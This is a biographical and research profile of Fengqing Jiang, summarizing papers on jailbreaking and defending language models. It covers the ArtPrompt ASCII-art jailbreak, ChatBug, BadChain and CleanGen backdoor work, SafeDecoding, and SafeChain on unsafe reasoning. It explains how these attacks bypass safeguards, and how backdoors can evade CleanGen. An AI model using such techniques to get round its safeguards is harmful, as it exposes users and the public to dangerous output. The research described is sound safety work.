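# Fengqing Jiang: doctoral research on the safety of language models at the University of Washington

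## Education, laboratory, collaborators and current position

Fengqing Jiang is a doctoral researcher in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Washington in Seattle, supervised by Radha Poovendran, a specialist in network security. Most of Jiang's papers concern the safety and security of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best known, ArtPrompt (2024), describes a way to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. The attacker draws a sensitive word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the model works out the word and answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Jiang does nearly all of this research with others, often the same few people.

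A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. To write an answer, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. This procedure does not separate harmful text from harmless text, so developers add safety alignment, which is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to answer a request it learned to refuse. Alignment usually involves fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Later fine-tuning can also weaken alignment, so the choice of training data affects safety. A reasoning model is an LLM that has learned to write out a long series of intermediate steps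 before it answers, and those steps can contain harmful material even when the answer does not.

### Education and internships

Jiang earned two bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering over the same four years, 2018 to 2022. A June 2026 copy of Jiang's homepage lists one from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, with highest honor and a minor in computer science, and one from Zhejiang University in China. Jiang began the doctorate at the University of Washington in 2022, after a spring as a machine learning engineering intern at Intel.

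Jiang was an applied scientist intern at Amazon in the summer of 2024. Since June 2025 Jiang has interned without a break, at Microsoft Research until September 2025, in the AI group of the data company Snowflake until April 2026, and then on Apple's Foundation Model team. In late June 2026 Jiang was still a doctoral student, and the program of the ACTION Institute's *2026 ACTION Annual Review and Knowledge Expo* (2026) listed Jiang's affiliation as the University of Washington.

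Jiang's homepage gives the aim of the research as "building better AGI system". AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The topics listed under that aim include safety and security, reinforcement learning (training by reward), reasoning, the training of agents that act on a user's behalf, and the production of artificial training data. Some of the joint papers are meant to make models more capable, including Magpie, which generates training data by prompting models that are already aligned. On Jiang's undated GitHub profile, Django-Jiang, Magpie's code has 861 stars, compared with 99 for the code of the ArtPrompt attack. Stars are bookmarks on the code-sharing site and only a crude measure of use.

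Jiang also lists two invited talks from 2025. The first was in February, to Varun Chandrasekaran's research group at Illinois. The second was in October at the University of Georgia, on "red-teaming" LLM agents, or deliberately attacking them to find their weaknesses. That year, SafeChain, on the safety of reasoning models, received an honorable mention at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR, and BadScientist, on AI-written papers that fool AI reviewers, won the best paper award at the Agents4Science conference. According to the ACTION Institute, the journalist Kathryn Hulick described ArtPrompt in *Science News Explores*, a magazine for readers aged nine and up.

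### The Network Security Lab and the ACTION institute

Jiang works in the Network Security Lab, which Poovendran founded and directs. The lab began in areas of security far removed from chatbots. Poovendran's faculty page at the University of Washington's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering (UW ECE) lists four fields: the security of wireless and sensor networks, privacy in public wireless networks, the protection of computer systems that control physical equipment, and adversarial modeling. Adversarial modeling means describing an attacker's goals, knowledge and resources precisely enough to analyze what the attacker can do and how a defender can respond. Of the lab's traditional fields, it applies most directly to language models, and it may help explain why Jiang's publications include defenses as well as attacks.

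Since 2023 Jiang has served on the student advisory board of the AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation (ACTION), a group of universities that develops AI to defend computer networks. The five-year project has $20 million from the US National Science Foundation, the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate and IBM, according to UW ECE's *Professor Radha Poovendran to be UW lead for NSF-funded ACTION Institute* (2023). It started on June 1, 2023. The University of California, Santa Barbara, leads it, with Giovanni Vigna, a computer scientist there, as director. Its members want to build security agents, programs that learn from cyberattacks and work with human analysts to detect and respond to them.

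Washington's share of the project is partly game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others choose. Poovendran and Sewoong Oh, a computer scientist at Washington, set out to model the contest between a security agent and an intruder whose intentions and abilities the agent does not know. Oh also brought a method for finding corrupted training data. According to Allen School (2023), an announcement from Washington's computer science school, examples that an attacker has added to the training data leave faint statistical traces in a model's internal representations, and tools from robust statistics can strengthen those traces enough to detect them. Oh planned to apply the method to networks of agents to identify events that belong to a larger attack.

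The advisory board, which the ACTION Institute calls its Student Advisory Council, runs exchange visits between member universities, and its members meet the National Science Foundation's visiting reviewers at the annual review. In January 2024, as part of outreach for the institute, Jiang (2024) asked the department to tell students about an ACTION summer fellowship in Santa Barbara with a stipend, housing and a place in a laboratory.

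At the third annual review, in June 2026, students from the institute's twelve campuses presented 19 posters, according to the ACTION Institute (2026). Jiang was named on two of them, BadScientist and SoSBench. SoSBench tests whether models help with dangerous science. Neither poster concerns network intrusions, but they were presumably included because the institute plans to build AI defenders, and a weakness in the model would become a weakness in the defender. The posters link Jiang's research to ACTION but don't show which papers the institute funded. The lab also works on other subjects. In the summer of 2026, the ACTION Institute reports, Poovendran supervised a student project on how the design of cyber insurance affects what companies spend on security.

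### From Trojans and federated learning to language models

Jiang's first paper from Washington, MDTD (August 2023), presents a detector for Trojans in neural networks and does not deal with language models. A Trojan, or backdoor, is behavior that an attacker hides in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor might label every picture correctly except those with a small yellow square in the corner.

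Other early papers deal with federated learning, in which many parties train one model without pooling their data. Usually, a central server sends the current model to all participants. Each trains it further on private data and returns only the changed parameters, the numbers inside the model. The server combines these into a new shared version and repeats the process. Because the server never receives the data, it has few ways to check whether participants are honest. A dishonest participant can return deliberately altered parameters, an attack known as model poisoning.

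ACE, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, is a model poisoning attack on contribution evaluation, the methods that estimate how much each participant has added to the shared model. These estimates matter when participants expect rewards in proportion to their help. Brave, from the same year, is a defense for settings with no central server, where participants exchange updates directly. It is designed to keep each participant's data private and to still work when some participants send false or arbitrary messages, a property known as Byzantine resilience.

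Jiang's work on federated learning and on language models overlapped for some months. *Fengqing Jiang*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp last updated in September 2024, dates the first LLM paper to November 2023, before either Brave or ACE. That paper is about weaknesses in applications that pass their users' questions to a language model. The research behind ACE may have begun well before its release, though, since Xu, its first author, dates the work on distributed algorithms to undergraduate and early doctoral years. Both lines of work concern systems that have to accept input from someone who cannot be fully trusted.

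Two papers from 2024 continue the work on Trojans. BadChain (January 2024) applies the backdoor idea to prompts that ask a language model to reason step by step, and CleanGen (June 2024) is a defense for language models that already contain a backdoor. Jiang also helped organize the LLM edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. A year later, Jiang helped organize a second NeurIPS contest, the Competition for LLM and Agent Safety (CLAS 2024).

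The ten papers that dblp records from Jiang's first two years at Washington show how closely the subjects overlapped.

| First posted | Paper | Subject | Jiang's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | MDTD | Detecting Trojans in neural networks | Third of seven |
| November 2023 | *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* | Weaknesses in software built on LLMs | First of seven |
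| January 2024 | Brave | Federated learning without a server | Second of five |
| January 2024 | BadChain | Backdoors in reasoning prompts | Second of six |
| February 2024 | SafeDecoding | Defense against jailbreaks | Second of six |
| February 2024 | ArtPrompt | Jailbreak by text picture | First of seven |
| May 2024 | ACE | Attack on federated learning | Second of six |
| June 2024 | Magpie | Artificial training data | Second of seven |
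| June 2024 | CleanGen | Defense against backdoors | Third of seven |
| June 2024 | ChatBug | Weakness in chat formats | First of five |

The same bibliography lists three 2021 papers under Jiang's name, on sprinters' movements, a formal method for parallel computing, and question answering in Chinese. Someone else may have written them.

### Collaborators

Poovendran is an author of all ten papers, and Luyao Niu of nine. According to *Luyao Niu CV*, Niu joined the Network Security Lab as a postdoctoral scholar and has mentored Jiang and Zhangchen Xu since 2022. By June 2026, Jiang's homepage listed Niu as a professor.

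Xu is Jiang's closest collaborator among the students and co-wrote eight of the ten papers. Jiang is first author and Xu second on ArtPrompt and ChatBug, and the order is reversed on SafeDecoding, ACE, Brave and Magpie. Author order is a rough guide to who did what, since Xu's homepage marks Jiang, Xu and Niu with asterisks on ArtPrompt, which usually means equal contribution. Jiang and Xu kept working together after 2024, studying how smaller models learn from the output of stronger ones. In June 2026 Xu was on leave from the doctorate to build a startup.

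Yuetai Li, another researcher at Washington, is co-first author of CleanGen with Xu and later worked with Xu and Jiang on TinyV, a paper about errors in the automatic checking of answers during reinforcement learning. Bhaskar Ramasubramanian was working with the lab before the LLM papers. Ramasubramanian, Niu and Poovendran were among the inventors on an earlier provisional patent for a defense against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Ramasubramanian worked with Jiang on MDTD, BadChain, ArtPrompt and CleanGen.

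Bill Yuchen Lin collaborated on SafeDecoding, Magpie and ChatBug, and brought experience in aligning language models that a network security group would not normally have. Lin's current position is less clear than the others'. UW ECE's *Bill Yuchen Lin* lists Lin as an affiliate assistant professor at Washington and an employee of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. That may be out of date, because LLMpeople's *Bill Yuchen Lin*, an online directory entry reviewed in March 2026, lists Lin as working at Elon Musk's company xAI and about to become an assistant professor at Washington.

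Two regular co-authors work at other universities. Bo Li, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, studies machine learning systems with guarantees of trustworthy behavior and co-wrote ArtPrompt, BadChain, ACE and the 2023 paper on LLM applications. Siebel School's *NSF supports new AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and OperatioN* describes Li as a principal investigator in the institute, known as ACTION. Li led its AI research in 2026, and Poovendran presented that part of the program at the June review. Zhen Xiang, now a professor at the University of Georgia, was the first author of BadChain, with Jiang second, and contributed to ArtPrompt a month later.

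## Attacks on chat models and defences that act while the model writes

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests using examples written in ordinary words, so the training relies on models recognising what the words mean. But text can also convey meaning through its shape, as in ASCII art, where keyboard characters form pictures. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *ArtPrompt* that requests containing text drawn this way got past the safety training of five models of the time: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The paper appeared at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing.

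### ViTC and the reading of text by shape

To measure how well models read such text, Jiang and colleagues built the Vision-in-Text Challenge (ViTC). Its easier part, ViTC-S, has 8,424 drawings of single characters, covering 36 letters and digits in 234 fonts each. The harder part, ViTC-L, has 8,000 drawings of strings two to four characters long, in ten fonts. The prompt specified whether the characters were digits or letters, and the model had to identify them.

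Accuracy counts only fully correct answers. For the longer strings, the average match ratio also gives partial credit, so reading "B7" as "B1" scores one half.

| Model | Accuracy, single characters | Accuracy, strings | Match ratio, strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 25.19% | 3.26% | 19.64% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 13.50% | 0.10% | 53.16% |
| Gemini Pro | 13.00% | 0.31% | 13.90% |
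| Claude 2 | 11.16% | 0.25% | 22.04% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 10.04% | 0.83% | 5.89% |

Blind guessing with the hint about digits and letters would get about 6% of the single characters right, so most of these models did only about twice as well as chance. Adding solved examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little.

According to Jiang and colleagues, the attack works despite such low scores because the rest of the request gives the model enough context to infer the missing word, while the drawing itself does not set off a refusal. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on part of ViTC-S, its accuracy on the remainder rose from 10.26% to 71.54%, but the share of attacks that drew the most harmful kind of answer fell only from 72% to 64%, or four answers out of 50. Better reading alone therefore did little for safety, and the model probably also needed examples of refusing requests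 in this form. Jiang and colleagues suggested including such text in safety training but left the test to later work.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the unwanted output. In the ArtPrompt experiments, GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success. With no restriction on the font, ArtPrompt averaged 52% across the five models, from 20% on Llama 2 to 78% on GPT-3.5. The same requests in plain words averaged 1%. Of three existing defenses, rewording each prompt before it reached the model worked best, but the average was still 39%.

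These rates are hard to compare between papers because they depend heavily on how each paper counts successes. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, count a request as a success if any of several tries works. By that rule, 58% of plain harmful requests succeeded against the older model Vicuna with five tries each, and 98% succeeded with 80.

Ars Technica reported on ArtPrompt on March 16, 2024, a month after the paper's release, according to an entry on the aggregator Best of AI, *ASCII art elicits harmful responses from 5 major AI chatbots* (2024). The Decoder covered both the attack and ViTC. The education company DeepLearning.AI named Jiang as the team's leader in its article *Art Attack*.

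### Evidence from newer models

Later models still read this kind of text badly when it is long. Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, tested it as a way to tell people from bots, using 500 random strings of 7 to 15 characters. When given the drawings as text, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash got no string fully right, although Gemini's answers were on average 39% similar to the correct ones. The strings are much longer than those in ViTC, so these scores do not mean that models have made no progress since 2024. Chong did not measure how well people read the strings, but *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (2025) cites an earlier comparison on reasoning tasks with ASCII art, in which language models scored 8% and people 94%.

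Chong suggests that this happens because a model receives text as one long sequence of tokens. Characters that line up vertically on the page are far apart in that sequence, and the same character can end up in different tokens on different lines.

Models do better when they can choose from a list. In *ASCIIBench*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave them ASCII pictures of things such as birds and aircraft, each with four possible labels. From the text alone, GPT-3.5 chose the correct label 40% of the time, GPT-5-mini 61% and the older but larger GPT-4o 76%. GPT-5-mini reached 77% when it received the picture as an image.

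Models that read ASCII art poorly do not necessarily have weak safeguards. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) used 11 attacks, including ArtPrompt, to request malware, and the results varied widely by model. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.73 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.58. Higher scores seem to mean more harmful answers, since a version of GPT-4o labeled "nosafe" scored 2.03 and the ordinary version scored 1.23.

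Resistance to other disguises has improved greatly. *aiXamine* (2026) scores resistance to requests written in code, with 100 as full resistance. GPT-4o scored 65 and GPT-5 scored 97, while Claude 3.5 scored 72 and Claude 4.5 almost 100. Attacks that revise the request after each refusal remained harder to stop, and against one of them GPT-5 scored 75 and Gemini 3 only 20. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found that fixed disguises almost never worked on newer models and that adaptive attacks worked more often. Luo and Han's results for models from 2024 and 2025 are less reassuring. With up to 36 tries per request, the best disguise worked on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4.

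Neither *aiXamine* nor Luo and Han tested ArtPrompt itself, so this evidence is indirect. It suggests that a fixed trick like ArtPrompt is now a small threat to the best-protected models and that a persistent attacker is a larger threat.

Two other papers from the same period found weaknesses elsewhere in the prompt. *ChatBug* (2024) showed that users can obtain harmful answers by exploiting the fixed format that marks who is speaking in a chat, which the model has to follow but they do not. *BadChain* (2024) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the worked reasoning examples in a prompt, without changing the model's training data or parameters.

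### SafeDecoding

Decoding is the step in which the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling methods draw at random from the likely ones. A defense at this step can change what a model writes without changing the model.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that when a jailbreak works, a token such as "Sure" is by far the most probable start to the answer. Tokens that would open a refusal, such as "Sorry", still rank near the top, so the defence only has to give them more weight.

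To set the weights, the method uses an "expert", a copy of the original model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful questions in 18 categories, had the original model answer each one twice, and kept the answers that GPT-4 classified as refusals. That gave at most 72 training examples, and the fine-tuning took less than a minute. They used the model's own refusals because outside examples would have changed the expert's wording, leaving the two models with fewer likely tokens in common.

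That overlap matters because the method chooses only among tokens that both models consider likely. At each step the two models rank their candidates, and the software moves down both lists together until at least five tokens appear on both. The original model's ranking favors useful answers and the expert's favors safe ones. For each shared token *x*, the software then computes a new probability:

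P(x) = p_original(x) + α × [p_expert(x) − p_original(x)]

An α of 0 gives the original model's probability, and an α of 1 gives the expert's. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which triples every difference between the two models' probabilities. Finally, the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The numbers in this example are invented, and it has only three tokens to keep the arithmetic short.

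| First token | Original model | Expert model | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 + 3 × (−0.18) | 0.06 |
| "Sorry" | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 + 3 × 0.15 | 0.70 |
| "As" | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 + 3 × 0.03 | 0.24 |

Here even the expert gives "Sure" a slightly higher probability than "Sorry", but the gap is much smaller than in the original model, and the formula amplifies that shift enough to put "Sorry" clearly ahead. On a harmless question, the two models should give mostly similar probabilities, so the answer changes little. When their probabilities differ sharply, the formula can produce a negative number, which is not a valid probability. But the main experiments use greedy decoding, which depends only on the ranking of the tokens.

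SafeDecoding applies the formula to the first two tokens and then lets the original model continue. Earlier research on jailbreaks had found that a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to comply, so the opening is the best place to intervene. Using the formula throughout would also slow the model down and make it too cautious with ordinary users. The approach fits the chat models of 2024 better than reasoning models, whose first tokens begin a chain of thought rather than the answer. Jiang's later SafeChain project changes how reasoning models reason.

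Xu and colleagues tested five small open models against six attacks. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates for each model.

| Model | No defense | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 40–100% | 0–9% |
| Llama 2 | 0–32% | 0–4% |
| Guanaco | 59–100% | 2–18% |
| Falcon | 62–96% | 0–12% |
| Dolphin | 82–100% | 24–100% |

The results for Dolphin, an "uncensored" model, show how much the defense depends on the original model's tendency to refuse. Even with the defense, DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in nested fictional scenes, succeeded every time against Dolphin.

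The defence reduced helpfulness and speed only slightly. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of 10, Vicuna fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2 from 6.38 to 6.07. Each token took 7% longer to generate on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2. The expert alone would have been a poor substitute, since the Vicuna expert scored only 3.46 on MT-Bench and often refused harmless questions.

The attack success rates probably make the defence look somewhat more effective than it is, because they come from a keyword check that treats any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as safe. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied. They call such cases rare, but that is about one response in eight, and the keyword check would count them as safe. The paper also reports harm ratings from GPT-4, which help correct for this. For DeepInception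 on Guanaco, the success rate fell from 100% to 2%, while the average harm rating fell only from 4.34 to 2.54 out of 5.

The choice of decoding method can also affect the result of a safety test. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) found that some prompts look safe only under the decoding setting used in the test. Xu and colleagues saw a mild version of this, as more attacks succeeded with random sampling than with greedy decoding.

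SafeDecoding needs the probabilities of both models and, to train the expert, the original model's weights. A company that runs its own model has these, but a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet usually does not. Luo and Han left decoding defenses out of their comparison for a similar reason, preferring easier-to-apply defenses that screen the prompt, rewrite it or screen the answer. They found no single best defense among those, but combinations worked well. Xu and colleagues found that one expert trained on Vicuna protected Llama 2 and Guanaco about as well as those models' own experts did. Reusing an expert saves some training, but the defender still needs the probabilities.

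Attackers who adapt are a more serious problem. All six attacks existed before SafeDecoding, so none was designed to get around a defense that stops after two tokens. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that tests of academic defenses can overstate security when the attackers do not adapt. Xu and colleagues expected new attacks and proposed randomly varying α and the number of protected tokens, but left this to future work.

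*Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a related defence for a faster decoding method, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Like SafeDecoding, it corrects the early tokens, and it kept some of its benefit when attackers delayed the harmful text until after the corrected part. The paper's reviewers considered those tests a good first step but limited. Early correction may therefore be harder to evade than it looks, but the tests don't establish that SafeDecoding itself would hold up.

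### CleanGen

SafeDecoding protects an uncompromised model from a hostile user, while *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) deals with a model that may itself be compromised. Many people download public models without knowing what data they were trained on. If an attacker added altered examples to that data, the model may contain a backdoor. The defender knows neither the trigger nor the unwanted text it produces, so they can't find the backdoor by searching for particular words.

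Li and colleagues look for an unusual preference instead. When the trigger is present, a backdoored model gives the attacker's tokens much higher probabilities than another model would. CleanGen therefore runs a second, weaker "reference" model alongside the first and computes a suspicion score for each token:

s = P_target(x) / P_reference(x)

If the score is 20 or more, the software discards the token and takes a replacement from the reference model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target model gives a token a probability of 0.90. If the reference model gives it 0.30, the score is 3 and the software keeps the token, but if the reference model gives it 0.03, the score is 30 and the software discards it. Because no probability can exceed 1, the method can only reject tokens to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.05 or less.

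Checking every token separately would be slow, so the target model writes four at a time and the reference model checks them together. If one fails, the software discards it and the rest of the group, which makes long groups wasteful. With a group length of *k* and a chance *q* that any token fails, Li and colleagues estimate the time relative to normal decoding as (k + 1)q / [1 − (1 − q)^k]. They measured *q* at 0.089, for which a group of four gives the lowest value, about 1.43. In practice, CleanGen took 1.30 times as long as normal decoding on average.

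The experiments tested CleanGen against five backdoor attacks on models with seven billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the attacker's chosen content appeared in the answer. CleanGen cut the success rate from 35% to 2% for a backdoor that slants opinions, from 45% to 0% for one that inserts code, and from 20% to 0% for one that promotes a brand. For two backdoors that produce harmful answers in chats, the rate fell from 77% to 3% and from 65% to 2%. Helpfulness hardly changed, and CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on prompts without a trigger. Fine-tuning the compromised model on clean data, a common remedy, left one of the chat backdoors with a 76% success rate.

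The reference model does not have to be clean. Li and colleagues also tested references with a different backdoor from the target's, and attack success stayed at 5% or below. But if the same attacker has compromised both models in the same way, both will give the unwanted tokens high probabilities, so the ratio will stay low and the defence will let the text through. They acknowledge this limitation but did not test it. A defender can reduce the risk by taking the reference from an unrelated source, but only from among models that split text into tokens in the same way as the target.

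The need for access to weights limits CleanGen less than SafeDecoding, because CleanGen is meant for people who have downloaded the model. Other researchers have since confirmed that it works when a suitable reference model is available. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that CleanGen cut the success rates of three backdoor attacks on Llama 2 from at least 90% to zero, but cautions that this result does not extend to users without a trusted reference model or token probabilities. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that CleanGen worked better than a competing defense against backdoors that slant a model's opinions, and attributes the difference to the reference model.

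An attacker who knows about the 5% limit can aim for unwanted text that an ordinary model would also find plausible. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) found that CleanGen stopped backdoors with a fixed, out-of-place output, but backdoors that switched the answer to a classification question still succeeded about 70% of the time. CleanGen also made the model worse at its normal task. A wrong label is still a normal-looking answer, so the reference model may well give it a probability above 5%. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these answers, and Li and colleagues found that a threshold of 5 did little harm to helpfulness in their own tests. At that threshold, a wrong answer would still get through if the reference model gave it a probability above 20%.

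## Training data for safety and reasoning

SafeDecoding and CleanGen correct a model's text as it is generated, without changing the model's parameters. From late 2024, Jiang and the same collaborators also studied how the choice of fine-tuning examples changes a model. SafeChain concerns safety, while three other joint papers concern capability, meaning how well models follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. Much of this research uses distillation, in which a student model learns from text written by a teacher model, which is usually stronger.

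### Whether reasoning models are safe

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, in which they can try several approaches and correct their own mistakes. This helps with mathematics and programming. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models are also safe. Harmful details in the chain of thought matter even if the final answer is a refusal, because some developers, including DeepSeek, show that text to users. The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL 2025, with Jiang as the first of eight authors.

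Checking such long responses by hand takes a lot of work, so Jiang and colleagues first looked for a reliable automatic grader. They gave six reasoning models 60 harmful requests each, labeled the 360 responses themselves and dropped 88 whose safety was unclear. On the other 272, the classifier Llama Guard matched the human labels 88.2% of the time. Three other graders scored between 80% and 86%. Searching for stock refusal phrases, the method behind SafeDecoding's attack success rates, was the least accurate, at 70.2%. Llama Guard misjudged about one in eight of the clear cases, so small differences between its scores mean little.

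The main tests used 310 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongReject and 250 disguised ones from WildJailbreak, whose prompts imitate tactics from real conversations. The first two columns show the share of safe responses under greedy decoding. The last column shows the share of 60 StrongReject requests for which all five randomly sampled responses were safe.

| Model | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | Five safe out of five |
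|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2% | 48.8% | 11.7% |
| R1-7B | 36.4% | 49.6% | 15.0% |
| R1-8B | 46.6% | 48.8% | 18.3% |
| R1-14B | 42.8% | 54.8% | 26.7% |
| R1-32B | 50.5% | 57.2% | 31.7% |
| R1-70B | 55.3% | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 62.8% | 78.3% |
| Skywork-o1 | 66.1% | 53.6% | 35.0% |
| QwQ | 97.1% | 64.0% | 93.3% |
| Sky-T1 | 51.4% | 50.4% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89.5% | 53.2% | 76.7% |
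| Kimi k1.5 | 76.4% | 46.4% | 41.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |

*Random sampling on the smaller test sets only.

The R1 models with a size in their names, in billions of parameters, are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from the full R1. With a few exceptions, the larger ones were safer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was clearly strong on both tests, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that no model was. They caution that the Claude, Gemini and Kimi services have external safety filters, which may make the models look safer than they are. All 13 models date from early 2025 or before.

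Safety also varied by subject. R1-70B responded unsafely to 66% of StrongReject's requests about non-violent crimes and to 20% of those about hate and discrimination. The paper's appendix describes hate as the weakest category, but its figures match the overall results only if they are rates of unsafe responses, which would make hate one of the safest categories.

Jiang and colleagues compared R1-70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model DeepSeek had started from, to see how training on long reasoning had affected safety. GPT-4o rated the original model's response safer in 45.7% of 350 pairs and R1-70B's safer in 32.3%. The pairs had already passed through a safety filter, so these percentages don't describe ordinary requests. The direction of the result agrees with *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs’ Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2025), which reports that further training for reasoning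 often makes models more harmful and gives the R1 series as an example.

Grading the two parts of each response separately showed how often they disagreed. These figures cover the R1 family.

| Chain of thought | Final answer | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

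On StrongReject, 22.4% of responses had harmful material only in the reasoning, so a grader that read only the answers would have passed them. Unsafe reasoning was followed by an unsafe answer 61% of the time on StrongReject and 82% on WildJailbreak, compared with 4% and 12% for safe reasoning. This doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the unsafe answers, since a well-disguised request could produce both.

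### Shortening and lengthening the reasoning

A better test is to change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. R1 models mark where their chain of thought begins and ends, so whoever runs the model can write that part in advance. Jiang and colleagues tried three versions:

- ZeroThink supplies an empty chain of thought, and the model goes straight to its answer.
- LessThink supplies one fixed sentence saying that the model can answer without much thinking.
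- MoreThink removes the closing marker each time the model tries to stop reasoning, and can add the word "Wait". It continues until it has done this ten times or the reasoning reaches 10,000 tokens.

The table gives the share of safe responses under greedy decoding.

| Model and test | Normal | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, StrongReject | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
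| R1-1.5B, WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 92.8% | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| R1-7B, StrongReject | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| R1-7B, WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| R1-70B, StrongReject | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| R1-70B, WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

Some of ZeroThink's safety gain is automatic, because an empty chain of thought can't contain anything harmful. But more than a third of the R1 family's answers had also been unsafe, and ZeroThink eliminated nearly all of those. Evidently, the models could still refuse after DeepSeek's fine-tuning, but their long reasoning interfered.

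The improvement from MoreThink is harder to explain, since unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones in the normal setting. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra steps let the model identify the danger and correct its response. In one of their examples, R1-8B starts listing possible ingredients for a weapon, then repeatedly corrects itself and refuses. The final answer is safe, but a user who can see the reasoning can still read the ingredients listed at the start.

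ZeroThink, LessThink and MoreThink are not good permanent fixes. The first two give up the reasoning that people use these models for, and MoreThink can add thousands of tokens to a response for a small gain in safety on disguised requests. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried training the models.

### The SafeChain dataset

Existing safety datasets consisted mostly of short answers without a chain of thought. To build one with reasoning, Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, divided equally between plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests and harmless counterparts of each. The harmless prompts mention sensitive subjects or look like jailbreaks, and training on them teaches the model not to refuse everything that seems suspicious.

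Jiang and colleagues used R1-70B to generate five responses to every prompt and Llama Guard to grade them. They kept a prompt only if all five responses were safe, then chose one of the five at random. This produced 40,000 examples, 55% of them harmless requests, for about $200 in computing. The filter keeps out unsafe responses, but it also discards the prompts that R1-70B handled badly, and a model trained on the data may learn most from those.

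They fine-tuned R1-7B and R1-8B on this dataset. For comparison, they also trained both models on the same prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, which have no long chain of thought. Three of the six reasoning benchmarks test mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024) and three test programming (HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench). XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, so a lower score is better.

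| Test | R1-7B | with SafeChain | with GPT-3.5 answers | R1-8B | with SafeChain | with GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 36.4% | 53.4% | 95.2% | 46.6% | 62.3% | 98.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 61.2% | 96.8% | 48.8% | 62.8% | 97.2% |
| XSTest refusals | 3.2% | 4.4% | 8.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 79.5% | 75.7% | 74.1% | 74.1% | 69.7% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 83.6% | 79.4% | 86.6% | 83.2% | 70.0% |
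| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 43.3% | 16.7% |
| HumanEval | 39.0% | 63.4% | 62.2% | 45.1% | 54.9% | 51.2% |
| MBPP | 38.9% | 49.7% | 48.9% | 28.3% | 29.9% | 28.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 40.4% | 40.5% | 17.4% |

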